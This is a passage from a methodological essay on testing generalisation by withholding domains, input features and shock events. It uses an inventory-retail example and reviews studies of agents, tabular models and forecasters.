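In *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024) tested a policy on new simulated inventory problems, not on withheld real products or dates. Each problem is defined by parameters such as mean demand, delivery delay and the cost of a missed sale. They trained one policy on randomly drawn problems, with the parameters as inputs, so that it could handle new problems without retraining, which is what "zero-shot" means. They compared it on 803 problems with a rule that orders up to a fixed level with a cap on each order, tuned separately for every problem. The single policy still had lower costs on average, by 0.5% to 0.9% where demand was steady and delays were fixed, and by about 4% where demand followed a cycle.

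Those figures assume that the policy is given the true parameters, which nobody knows for a new product. When the policy had to estimate demand from sales, its profit over the first 200 periods was 7.3% lower than with the true parameters, in the problems where a missed sale cost nine times as much as holding a unit for one period. Over 2,000 periods the loss shrank to 1.1%. If a period is a week, 200 periods is almost four years, and many products don't stay on sale that long.

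All 803 problems also lie inside the ranges that Temizöz and colleagues used for training, where mean demand runs from 2 to 12 and the cost of a missed sale from 2 to 100. A given combination may never have appeared in training, but similar ones on all sides of it did. Outside those ranges, the policy's advantage over the tuned rule shrank. On average over the problems with steady demand and fixed delays, the policy did worse than the rule once mean demand reached 15 or the cost of a missed sale reached 150. Training on wider ranges improved results in these cases, but it took about 24 hours instead of 16 and made the policy slightly worse on the original problems.

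## Withholding whole domains

A policy that has passed a test on withheld products is probably ready for a new shampoo. The shop already sells forty shampoos, and customers will buy the new one in much the same way, so the shampoo is a new entity in a familiar domain. Power-grid load, the total power that customers draw, would be a new domain for the same policy. Every afternoon, the grid's operator decides how much generation to schedule for each hour of the next day to match the load. As in the shop, demand is uncertain and a shortage costs more than a surplus. But surplus power is harder to store than unsold shampoo, and a shortage can black out a city.

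A domain-level split applies the rule for entities to domains, so no domain appears in both training and test. A policy tested on a new shampoo can use what it learned from other shampoos, but one trained on a shop has learned nothing about electricity. It can only carry over what the two domains share, such as holding more in reserve when shortages are expensive. The grid may not supply the same inputs either, a problem the next section covers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. An evaluator who withholds a domain therefore assumes that it shares some structure with the training domains, and should be able to say what that structure is.

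A domain-level split usually separates entities as well, because most products belong to one domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes an exception in a popular image benchmark, where each domain consists of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version makes every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so a model tested on digits at 45 degrees has already seen the same digits at 30 degrees in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count this as leakage and use different digits for each domain. The retailer would have the same problem if it withheld its garden centres but trained on supermarkets that sold the same bags of compost.

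Researchers also differ widely in how broadly they define "domain". *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain and reserves "cross-domain" for moves such as shopping to mathematics. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats every app or website as its own domain, which is closer to what we have been calling an entity. Two "out-of-domain" scores can therefore come from tests of very different difficulty.

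### Three ways to arrange the test

Suppose the retailer has sorted its products into eight domains. It could withhold each domain in turn, train on one domain and test on the other seven, or permanently set two domains aside.

| Design | Training runs | Domains in each run | Scores on withheld domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one domain out | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Train on one, test on the rest | 8 | 1 | 56 |
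| Fixed set of two withheld domains | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Leaving out one domain at a time makes good use of scarce domains, because each one serves as a test. The average score estimates how well the training method would do on a ninth domain, provided the ninth comes from the same source as the other eight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz express this as an assumption that all the domains are drawn from one "meta-distribution", a probability distribution over domains. That assumption is plausible for a chain of garden centres when the other domains include groceries and furniture, but not for a power grid.

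The average across the eight runs evaluates the training method rather than any one policy. Each run produces a different policy, and the retailer will probably deploy a ninth, trained on all the data, that has not been tested on a withheld domain. The average can also hide large differences between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ordinary training on pooled data from a benchmark of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Accuracy averaged 85.7%, but was 97.8% with photographs withheld and 78.0% with cartoons withheld.

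The cost grows quickly once an evaluator also tunes the method and repeats the runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, tried twenty settings for each algorithm and test domain, and did the whole study three times. They trained 45,900 neural networks. (After all that, none of the specialised algorithms clearly beat ordinary training on the pooled data.)

Training on one domain and testing on the rest is the harshest design. It shows which training domains produce skills that transfer, and it suits researchers who have only a few domains. But a policy trained only on furniture may fail on groceries because its training lacked variety, so the result tends to understate what broad training could achieve.

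A fixed withheld set is the cheapest option, and the only one of the three that tests a single policy, which the retailer can then deploy unchanged. It also lets different research groups compare results. In return, the claim rests on the choice of domains. If the evaluator picks them at random from a large pool, the score says something about the rest of the pool. If the pool has eight members and the evaluator picks two by hand, the score is mostly about those two. (A later section covers how many domains a test needs.)

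### Training on one environment out of four

Liu and colleagues used the harshest design to find out what happens to a language-model agent's other abilities when its training covers only one kind of task. Such an agent reads a text description of its situation, writes an action, and reads what happened next. They chose four simulated environments:

- **WebShop** is an online shop in which the agent looks for a product that matches a request, such as a shirt of a given colour, size and maximum price.
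- **ALFWorld** is a house in which it does chores, such as putting two knives in a drawer.
- **SciWorld** is a laboratory in which it might have to find out whether a substance conducts electricity.
- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which it pushes a box across a small grid to a target. It can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good.

Liu and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. Its scores there were too low to show a decline, so they prepared two starting checkpoints (saved versions of the model). They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. They trained the second to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the first checkpoint's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

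From each starting checkpoint, they trained an agent on one environment for 150 steps and tested it on the others. They averaged the success rate over the last four saved versions, from steps 105 to 150, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. These are the success rates, in per cent, from the second starting checkpoint:

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
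| Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training on ALFWorld added 60.6 points there. Meanwhile WebShop fell from 38.3 to 30.5, Sokoban from 14.1 to 9.8 and SciWorld from 18.0 to 10.0. In fact, all twelve scores on environments outside the training run fell. The average loss ranged from 2.2 points after training on SciWorld to 6.7 after training on ALFWorld. Some of the individual differences are only a couple of points, and the averages over three seeds come without error bars, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one cell. (A separate comparison in the same paper puts WebShop at 17.8 after ALFWorld training. The 30.5 comes from the main results.)

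However, the second checkpoint had already trained on three of the four test environments before these runs began, so those three were not strictly withheld. The table therefore mostly measures forgetting, which Liu and colleagues set out to prevent, and is weaker evidence about how an agent copes with something new.

The same pair of training and test environments can show a gain or a loss depending on what the model had learned beforehand. The first checkpoint had practised WebShop only briefly, and its WebShop score fell from 34.4 to about 15 after training on either ALFWorld or Sokoban. The second checkpoint lost at most 8 points on WebShop. Neither checkpoint had practised Sokoban, but the first checkpoint's Sokoban score rose slightly after training on ALFWorld (12.5 to 14.0) or WebShop (to 12.8), whereas the second's fell every time.

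A side experiment by Liu and colleagues is a good argument for testing across domains, because in-domain scores alone would have favored the agent that did much worse on the other domain. They trained some agents to act immediately, without first writing out their reasoning. From the first checkpoint, the agent trained this way on ALFWorld did slightly better there than the one that reasoned, at 77% against 73%. On WebShop, it succeeded 0.8% of the time, against 15.2% for the agent that reasoned.

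### Similar domains and transfer

Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and surface similarity aren't the main factors in how well training transfers between domains. SciWorld is close to being a harder ALFWorld, with the same sort of rooms, doors and objects to pick up, while Sokoban is a list of grid coordinates. Yet scores on SciWorld fell to 10.0 after training on ALFWorld and only to 13.0 after training on Sokoban. Liu and colleagues propose that transfer depends more on the amount of information in each observation, which they measure in characters, and the difficulty of planning, which they measure by the average number of steps in an attempt. Sokoban and SciWorld rank fairly high on both, WebShop needs little planning, and ALFWorld's observations are short.

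The Sokoban comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ALFWorld agent had learned much more in its own environment (a gain of 60.6 points, against 35.7). To address this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for another 150 steps, until it had gained 68.4. It still lost less than the ALFWorld agent when averaged over the other three environments, but its SciWorld score was now 9.7, slightly below the ALFWorld agent's 10.0. ALFWorld's resemblance to SciWorld therefore gave no visible advantage, but once the two agents had learned a similar amount, there was no longer evidence that Sokoban is better preparation for SciWorld.

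Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" because they had only four domains. Four domains can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a researcher who tried 24 irrelevant properties would expect one to match the observed ranking by chance. Neither of the two proposed properties matches it alone.

They therefore ran a more direct test, adding irrelevant text to the observations during training, such as advertisements in WebShop or extra crockery in ALFWorld. This changes the amount of information without changing the task. Agents trained this way did better on the other environments in all six comparisons, by 5.7% to 42.5% in relative terms. This is much better evidence for the first factor than the ranking is. Nobody has run the equivalent test for planning difficulty, which is hard to change without changing the task.

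Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with five environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and got some opposite results. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, another open model. Scores on environments not used in training rose by a little over 3 points on average. Training on ALFWorld raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas Liu and colleagues had seen a fall.

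The studies differ in their models and scoring, but the models' earlier training may explain most of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints had already been trained on WebShop, so they had specific skills they could lose. Xi and colleagues started from a general-purpose model without that training, and it may have benefited from learning to act step by step in any environment.

Xi and colleagues also treat similarity as more important. Their 7-billion-parameter model's largest gain was 18.5 points on WebShop, after training on SearchQA, in which an agent answers questions with the help of a search engine. They attribute the gain to both environments depending on searching. Their example supports this, since the original model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one picked out the key details.

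Perhaps similarity in what the agent has to do matters more than similarity in what it reads, which would fit both studies, though this kind of explanation is easy to find after seeing the scores. Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but cut the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3. The two environments were equally similar in both cases, so similarity can't explain the difference, and an evaluator has to test a policy to know whether it transfers.

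### A hard case: product categories in WebShop

Similarity is also a problem when the evaluator draws the boundaries, because the withheld domains may be too close to the training domains to count as new. In *Skill0.5*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a method for training agents with written advice, which they call skills, and test it on withheld parts of WebShop. They used keywords to sort the environment's 12,087 shopping requests into seven categories. They trained on four (apparel, electronics, footwear and "Other") and tested on 207 requests from the three they withheld (accessories, beauty and health, and home decor).

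The "Other" category holds the requests that matched no keyword, more than 60% of the total. A request for a "vitamin C serum" belongs in beauty, but with keywords like "makeup" and "shampoo" it would land in "Other" and be used for training. Zhu and colleagues give the size of each category in an appendix but don't list the keywords, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

They cut "Other" from about 6,600 training requests to 1,000 so that it wouldn't dominate the other categories. This reduces the number of misfiled requests from the withheld categories, but perhaps by less than the size of the cut suggests. They used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the request least like those already chosen, so a few serums among thousands of unrelated requests would probably be more likely to be selected than in a random draw. If one in twenty of the 1,000 were really for a serum,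 a lamp or a handbag, the agent would have trained on 50 requests from the withheld categories.

Even if every product were sorted correctly, accessories might not be very different from apparel. Finding a brown leather belt in medium for under $30 is much the same task for the agent as finding a brown cotton shirt in the same size and price range. The website, the buttons and the search engine are identical. Zhu and colleagues say that the withheld categories have attributes and matching rules "entirely absent from training". That may be true of some beauty products, but it seems unlikely for belts.

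The success rates suggest that the categories are close:

| | WebShop, trained categories | WebShop, withheld | ALFWorld, trained task types | ALFWorld, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5 | 3.9 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.6 | 32.3 | 80.5 | 43.4 |
| Skill0.5 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 93.1 | 58.5 |

On WebShop, training helped about as much on the withheld categories as on the others. This is more likely because the categories are parts of one domain than because the agents generalise well across domains. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues also trained agents on three types of ALFWorld chore and withheld three more, such as heating an object or examining it under a lamp, and the same two training methods left gaps of 35 to 37 points. Methods that could erase the difference between real domains should have reduced those gaps further. The WebShop results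 are also imprecise, since a success rate near 40% on 207 requests has a margin of about 7 points either way.

During the test, the Skill0.5 agent can look up written advice for the withheld category. The setup is fair, since a company might well have such advice ready when it adds a category, but the result applies only to new categories that already have written instructions. The advice can't explain why the gap is so small, because ordinary reinforcement learning also had almost no gap without it.

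Two fairly easy checks could settle much of this. Reading 200 of the "Other" requests would show roughly how many belong in another category. Comparing an agent trained without "Other" with one trained without 1,000 requests from across all the training categories would show whether "Other" was helping with the withheld categories. Until then, it is safer to read the WebShop result as a test on new product categories in a familiar shop.

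### Separate splits for separate changes

In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles and colleagues had already shown how to test different kinds of novelty separately. Their dataset contains 715,142 recordings of people carrying out tasks on Android phones, such as adding a product to a shopping basket. They trained an agent to imitate the recordings and tested it on five splits.

Rawles and colleagues split their data in five ways. The first split was random. The second trained on versions 10 to 12 of Android and tested on version 13. The next two tested new wording. For these, a language model blanked out either the subjects or the verbs in each instruction. Blanking the subjects turns "add acer nitro to the cart on target" into a template for adding something to the cart on some website. All instructions with the same template then went on the same side of the split. Without this step, two instructions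 that differed by a single word could have landed on opposite sides. The fifth split withheld whole apps and websites.

The score is the average share of steps at which the agent's action matched the person's. Rawles and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a general language model, with no examples and no training on the recordings.

| Withheld | Imitation agent | PaLM 2, no training |
|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | 73.1 | 30.9 |
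| Android version | 63.2 | 31.6 |
| Instructions, by subject template | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| Instructions, by verb template | 70.4 | 32.6 |
| Apps and websites | 59.7 | 25.3 |

The scores are now only of historical interest, but the design is still useful. The imitation agent scored 3 to 5 points lower with new wording, 10 points lower on a new version of Android, and 13 points lower on new apps and websites. These results tell a developer to worry more about redesigned screens than about unusual phrasing. A single split that mixed all these changes would have produced a lower score without showing which change was responsible. But real phones change in several ways at once, and the separate splits don't show whether the losses add together.

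PaLM 2 had no training recordings to depend on, so withholding apps and websites took nothing away from it, but it still scored about 6 points lower on that split. The tasks in that test may have been harder. They were a different mix, because Rawles and colleagues had to leave out the single-step tasks and the Google apps, which were too few to divide. Part of the imitation agent's 13-point drop may therefore be unrelated to novelty. On the new version of Android, PaLM 2 did no worse than on the random split, so the imitation agent's 10-point drop there looks more like a real effect of the change. Both comparisons are rough, because PaLM 2 attempted only 288 recordings per split and its scores have margins of error of 5 or 6 points.

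### Reference scores for a domain test

A score on a withheld domain means little without other scores to compare it with, and three comparisons are especially useful.

Comparing a trained policy with its untrained starting model shows whether training helped or hurt. In the study by Liu and colleagues, adding irrelevant text to WebShop training improved the second checkpoint's scores in other domains by 33%. But two of the three scores behind that figure were still lower than before any WebShop training, so the extra text had mostly reduced the damage. When a policy starts from random weights, as inventory policies often do, the starting model is too easy to beat. A simple baseline can take its place, such as ordering up to a set level tuned on the training domains.

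An in-domain test shows whether training worked. If a policy trained on groceries does badly on groceries, its failure in the garden centres is little evidence about transfer. The drop from the in-domain score to the withheld score can be a misleading measure of the effect of a new domain, although researchers often use it as one. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts for classifiers and other predictors, explains why. In one of its datasets, a model trained on photographs of European fields has to find heads of wheat in photographs of North American fields. In some regions wheat grows more densely and the heads are harder to tell apart. If the test regions are like that, even a model trained there would score lower, and the drop would overstate the effect of moving between continents.

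The remedy is a policy trained on the withheld domain itself. Suppose the retailer's policy earns 85% of the oracle's profit on new groceries and 60% in the garden centres, and a policy trained on garden centres earns 65% there. The 25-point drop then has two parts:

$$85 - 60 = (85 - 65) + (65 - 60).$$

Of the 25 points lost, 20 are due to garden centres being hard to predict and only five to the policy's lack of experience with them. Without the third policy, the retailer might have spent a year collecting garden-centre data to recover all 25 points, when the data could have recovered only five.

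The starting score and the score after training on the withheld domain also give a scale for comparing domains. If $s_0$ is the starting model's score, $s$ is the transferred policy's score and $s^*$ is the score of a policy trained on the withheld domain, the transferred policy has achieved a share

$$\frac{s - s_0}{s^* - s_0}$$

of the available improvement. Xi and colleagues report all three numbers, because each of their environments takes a turn as the training domain. After training on SearchQA, their larger model gained 18.5 points on WebShop and 13.3 on BabyAI, so WebShop looks like the better case of transfer. But training on WebShop itself gains 57.9 points, and training on BabyAI gains 21.8. The shares are 32% and 61%, which reverses the order.

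The third reference needs data from the withheld domain, so the evaluator must split that domain's entities into two groups, train the reference policy on one, and score both the reference and transferred policies on the other. The evaluator must also keep the reference policy's results away from anyone still designing the transferred policy, or the domain is no longer withheld.

A small domain may not have enough data to train a reference policy, so *WILDS* never trains on the test domain alone. Where it can, it replaces some of the training data with examples from the test domain, keeping the training set the same size. On the wheat photographs, a model trained on such a mixture scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for one trained without the test regions, so most of that 13.7-point gap comes from the shift. A mixed model has to work on both continents, so it may do slightly worse than a specialist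 with plenty of data. But if the specialist would have only a few weeks of sales from two garden centres, the transferred policy could easily beat it, and a share above 100% would then mean only that the reference policy was short of data.

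## Withholding sets of input features

Suppose the retailer starts selling spare parts for industrial machines. Its supermarket policy takes a promotion calendar as an input, but the spare-parts business runs no promotions. It records a maintenance index instead, which rises as customers' machines come due for servicing. A test on spare parts therefore exposes the policy to both a new domain and an input that was absent from training.

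*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a feature shift, in which the list of inputs changes, from a distribution shift, in which the list stays the same but the data change.

### Four ways an input can change

| Change | Supermarkets (training) | Spare parts (test) | Does the feature set change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Promotion calendar | None | Yes |
| New | None | Maintenance index | Yes |
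| Renamed or measured differently | Delivery time in days | Lead time in hours | Yes |
| Same input, different effect | Public holidays raise sales | Public holidays lower sales, because factories close | No |

An evaluator can find missing and new inputs by comparing two lists of columns. A change of unit is easier to overlook, especially if the column keeps its name. If a policy trained on delays in days receives a delay of 72 hours, it will run without an error but plan for a delay of 72 days.

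In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct conversions improve predictions. They took real values from an American health survey, invented an outcome to predict, and gave the training and test tables different scales and codes. With 32 labelled examples from the test table, supplying the correct conversions cut the squared error by about 26% of the outcome's variance when the tables differed most. With more examples, the benefit fell to about 3% of the variance because the model could learn most of the conversion from the data.

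A change in a feature's effect is a form of concept shift. In *Predicting Practically?*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found an example at a large American online retailer, where customers who received more promotional emails were more likely to leave in the training period but less likely to leave in the later period.

### Which policies can take the test

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, each with its own weights. If it has twelve inputs and the new domain supplies only nine features, the evaluator has to fill in values for the other three. The same network has no input for a thirteenth feature.

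One remedy is masking, in which the designer reserves a slot for every feature that any domain might supply and adds a second input that is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is missing. Masking prepares the network for missing features but not for new ones. The maintenance index's slot would have been empty throughout training, so its weights would be as uninformative as the embedding of a withheld product's code.

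Another remedy is a shared encoding, which uses the same weights to process each feature together with information identifying it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) tests this on policies that control a simulated fluid from sensor readings. When the researchers moved the sensors, a standard network performed worse than one that used the sensors' positions.

A language model can accept "maintenance index: 0.8" and a sentence explaining it as input, so it can be tested on any inputs that can be written as text.

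A policy that orders up to a fixed level uses only the stock position, so it can also be tested this way, but changing the other features won't alter its score. *Reward as Observation* (2026) applies the same idea to learned policies whose only inputs are rewards and actions. Replacing a driving task's flat graphics with a 3D rendering did not affect such a policy. An unchanged score is useful if the sensors are unreliable, but it isn't evidence that a policy can use a new input.

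### Removing features: TabFSBench

The most systematic measurements concern missing features in prediction, not decision-making. Cheng and colleagues trained 24 models on twelve datasets, on subjects from credit risk to bicycle rentals. At test time, they removed single features, random subsets, or features in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They replaced each missing value with the feature's average in the training data, or with its most common value there if the feature was categorical.

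These are the changes in accuracy on the four datasets with two possible answers, relative to each model's accuracy with all features:

| Model | 20% removed | 80% removed | 100% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | −6.5% | −31.0% | −35.3% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | −3.5% | −23.8% | −33.2% |
| NODE (neural network) | −0.9% | −10.9% | −17.9% |
| TabLLM (language model adapted to tables) | −2.2% | −6.6% | −8.0% |

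Cheng and colleagues see promise in the adapted language models, but the last column is a reason for caution. Every feature is removed there, so all rows look the same and no model can do better than always giving the most common answer. TabLLM's small loss in that column therefore can't come from skill at handling missing features. Some of the difference between models probably comes from which answer each gives by default.

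The size of a drop in performance is also a poor guide to which model to use. On the four datasets with numerical outcomes, removing 80% of the features more than doubled CatBoost's error but raised that of TabTransformer, a neural network, by only 0.3%. With those features removed, CatBoost still ranked second of 20 models and TabTransformer eighteenth. TabTransformer's error rose so little because it already performed poorly with all the features, when it ranked nineteenth.

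Removing more important features hurt performance more. The loss had a correlation of 0.74 with the sum of the removed features' correlations with the outcome. Models retrained on the reduced tables did better than the original models did with the gaps filled in, so part of the loss came from the original models' reliance on the removed features, not just from the missing information.

TabFSBench doesn't test new features. Cheng and colleagues note that conventional models discard them, so the score cannot change and doesn't show whether a model could have used them.

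### Adding features that training never had

Forecasting research has made more progress on handling new inputs. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) explain in *$t_0$* that many earlier neural forecasters fixed the number of covariates (input series other than the one to forecast) before training, so changing it meant retraining. Some newer models accept any number and work out each covariate's effect from the recent history of the series they are forecasting.

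Auer, Parthipan and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning*, trained one such model, COSMIC, without any dataset that included covariates. They built each training example as follows:

1. Take a series from the training data.
2. Draw other series, real or artificial, to act as covariates.
3. Draw a random rule for each covariate's effect, such as adding twice yesterday's value whenever the covariate is high. Some rules have no effect at all.
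4. Add the effects to the original series, and train the model to forecast the result.

The covariates have no names and their effects change from one example to the next, so the model has to infer each effect from the history rather than memorise it. On real data, COSMIC beat other pretrained forecasters on 9 of 11 datasets with covariates.

Meyer and colleagues measured the value of covariates by running the same trained model with and without them. The model's skill score is the percentage by which it reduces error compared with repeating the values from one season earlier. Covariates with known future values, such as a promotion calendar, raised this score by 6.3 percentage points over 30 tasks. Covariates known only up to the present raised it by 2.7 points.

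This approach can also handle an input whose effect differs between domains, since the model learns the effect separately for each series. But it needs a history in which the input varied. If the maintenance index stayed flat all year, the model can't predict the effect of a jump, and a part launched yesterday has no history. COSMIC's training assumes that an effect stays the same throughout the history and the forecast, so the model would still get the forecast wrong if the effect reversed next week. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests a related weakness by setting covariates to future values that the model has not seen.

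There is little direct evidence on decision policies. The fluid-control test moves sensors without introducing a new kind of input. *InvEvolve* tests ordering policies on retail data with unfamiliar features, but the domain changes at the same time. Better forecasts should usually lead to better orders, though we can't calculate a retailer's savings from a forecaster's gain of 6.3 points.

### Giving each method the same information

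Methods that use different inputs are hard to compare fairly. In the *InvEvolve* retail test, the inputs include each product's name and category. A language model can infer from the word "strawberries" that unsold ones will rot. The textbook rules don't use these features and, as the paper acknowledges, standard deep-learning methods can't easily use text. If the language model performs better, the reason may be the extra information rather than a better way of choosing orders.

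An evaluator can separate the two by running the comparison twice, first giving every method only the numerical inputs that all of them can use, then giving every method all the inputs in a form it can read. For the second run, the evaluator might convert each product description into an estimated shelf life for the networks, and replace average demand in a textbook rule with a forecast that uses the features. If the language model's lead disappears once the other methods have the shelf-life estimate, the lead came from access to the text.

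Every method should also get the same length of sales history and any notes on units. It helps to run each method without the features too, as Meyer and colleagues did, to measure how much it gains from them.

### Separating the domain from its features

If every domain has its own features, withholding a domain also withholds its features. Suppose the supermarket policy earns 85% of the oracle's profit on withheld groceries and 55% on spare parts. The evaluator can't tell whether the 30-point drop occurred because spare parts sell differently or because the input features were new to the policy.

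A two-by-two design can answer this if both domains record both sets of features. Suppose the old features are the discount and the day of the week, and the new ones are the supplier's backlog and the price of fuel. The evaluator trains one policy on supermarkets with the old features and tests it on all four combinations. The scores here are invented:

| | Old features | New features |
|---|---|---|
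| Supermarkets (old domain) | 85 | 77 |
| Spare parts (new domain) | 75 | 55 |

Changing only the features costs 8 points, and changing only the domain costs 10. If the two losses simply added up, the policy would earn 85 − 8 − 10 = 67 on spare parts with new features. It earns 55, and the difference is the interaction:

$$(55 - 75) - (77 - 85) = -12.$$

Switching to the new features lowered the policy's performance by 8 points in supermarkets and 20 in spare parts. Perhaps the policy can manage when either the inputs or the sales patterns are familiar, but has too little information it can use when both change. The 20-point figure is the useful one for the retailer, because it could recover that much by recording discounts and weekdays for its spare parts.

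The new features may also be less informative than the old ones. As with a new domain, a policy trained on them gives a reference score. If that policy earned 80 in supermarkets, 5 of the 8 points the original policy lost there would be due to poorer information, and the other 3 would be due to its not having been trained on the new features.

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four scores instead of two. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error is 4.2 points for a difference between two scores and 6 points for the interaction. The 12-point interaction in the example is then only two standard errors from zero.

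The larger difficulty is that some features exist in only one domain. Strawberries have no maintenance index, so nobody can test the supermarket half of that comparison. The evaluator can instead withhold some of the features that both domains record from training, but the result then applies to those features and not to the maintenance index.

### Features as domain labels

Domain-specific features can also let a policy identify the domain during training. If only spare parts have a maintenance index, for example, its presence marks a product as a spare part. The policy can then learn a separate ordering rule for each domain and choose between them by which features are present. Such a policy will do well on new products in the training domains but will have no rule for a new domain.

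*InvEvolve* randomly drops features within each domain, so the same domain appears with many different column lists. This weakens the link between a domain and its column list and also trains the policy on missing inputs.

The remedy is only partial, because dropping a feature in one domain doesn't make it appear in another. Suppose spare parts have three features found nowhere else, and the designer drops each independently with probability one half. At least one remains in 87.5% of cases ($1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$), and one is enough to identify the domain. Even when all three are dropped, a long run of days without a sale may reveal the domain. Dropping features also removes information that the policy could have used.

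Another option is to add irrelevant columns to every domain. Meyer and colleagues added decoy covariates with no effect to their training data, though for forecasting rather than to hide the domain. If some supermarket examples contained a meaningless "maintenance index", that column would no longer reliably identify the domain.

### Scrambling feature names

A maintenance index that is absent from a policy's training data may still have appeared in a language model's pretraining data. Renaming the features without changing their values shows how much the model relies on the names.

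Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, did this with five language models on 20 scientific datasets. Each model saw five examples and predicted further cases. The table gives the median gain in $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, compared with showing no names:

| Names and values | Gain in $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
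| Correct names, values rescaled | 0.234 |
| Names shuffled among the features | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

The names helped when they matched the data, but relevant words attached to the wrong columns barely helped. Omitting the names also changes the prompt's layout, which could have affected the result, so Ma and colleagues ran another version with neutral codes in place of the names. Correct names still added 0.305.

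Replacing feature names with neutral codes is a different test from scrambling them, because a fall in the score after scrambling may mean that the correct names helped or only that the wrong ones misled the model. Sheem and colleagues tested TabLLM both ways, scoring it by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a credit dataset, correct names beat scrambled names by 0.066 but were no better than neutral codes. On a banking dataset, correct names beat neutral codes by 0.089, but scrambled names did slightly better than correct ones. An evaluator who had only scrambled the names would have concluded that correct names helped on the credit dataset but not on the banking dataset, the opposite of what the comparison with neutral codes showed.

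This mistake seems to be common. Sheem and colleagues checked 18 published claims that such knowledge improves predictions, and only one had a control that clearly isolated the benefit. The estimated benefit of names can also depend on the choice of neutral codes. Across 24 assignments of codes, it changed sign on four of nine datasets, so several assignments are worth trying.

Names matter less as the number of examples grows. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the gain fell from 0.343 with five examples to 0.04 with a hundred. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) used 250 examples, and replacing names and categories with codes raised the error rate by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The name "day of week" may therefore add little for an ordering policy with a hundred days of history. The name of a public holiday could matter much more, because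 the holiday might occur only twice in that time.

That becomes a weakness if the effect has changed. Ma and colleagues also gave the models physical formulas with two inputs, and examples in which the inputs' roles were the reverse of what their names implied. They scored the predictions from +1 (following the names' usual meaning) to −1 (following the reversed roles). After five contradictory examples, the median score was −0.86 without names and −0.24 with them. Gemini 3 Flash relied on the names far more than DeepSeek-V3.2 did. A model that relies heavily on names might keep ordering extra spare parts for public holidays even after the factories had closed on several of them.

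## Withholding shock events

An evaluator can withhold a product, a domain or a feature by leaving out certain rows or columns. A shock such as a port strike is harder to withhold because it delays thousands of products in the same weeks, and orders stay disrupted long after the strike ends. A claim that a policy "handles shocks" can also mean several things, each of which requires leaving different data out of training.

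### Four kinds of shock test

Suppose the retailer has been through a few short port strikes and wants to know how its policy would cope with another disruption.

| Test | Example | Training must leave out | Training may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| New occurrence | Another one-week strike | That strike, for every product | Other strikes of similar length |
| Greater severity | A six-week strike | Every strike above a chosen length | Shorter strikes |
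| New kind | A strike, for a policy that has never met one | Every strike, and any other event that delays deliveries in the same way | Shocks that work differently, such as panic buying |
| New domain | A strike that hits the garden centres | All strikes in the garden centres, and the tested strike everywhere | Earlier strikes in the supermarkets |

A policy receives only the effects of a shock, so shocks with different names can give it the same inputs. If a computer failure at customs holds up containers for a week, deliveries arrive late and stock runs down, just as in a strike. A policy trained on customs failures has in effect been trained on strikes too. To test a new kind of shock, the evaluator should write down which inputs the shock disturbs, and in which direction, then withhold every event with the same pattern.

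Testing a policy on shocks more severe than those in training requires a measure of severity, such as the number of days that deliveries ran late. The test event must also be clearly more severe than the worst event in training. For example, a 21-day strike is barely a test if training included a 20-day strike.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network for weather forecasting, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and the others with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, either worldwide or only in the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

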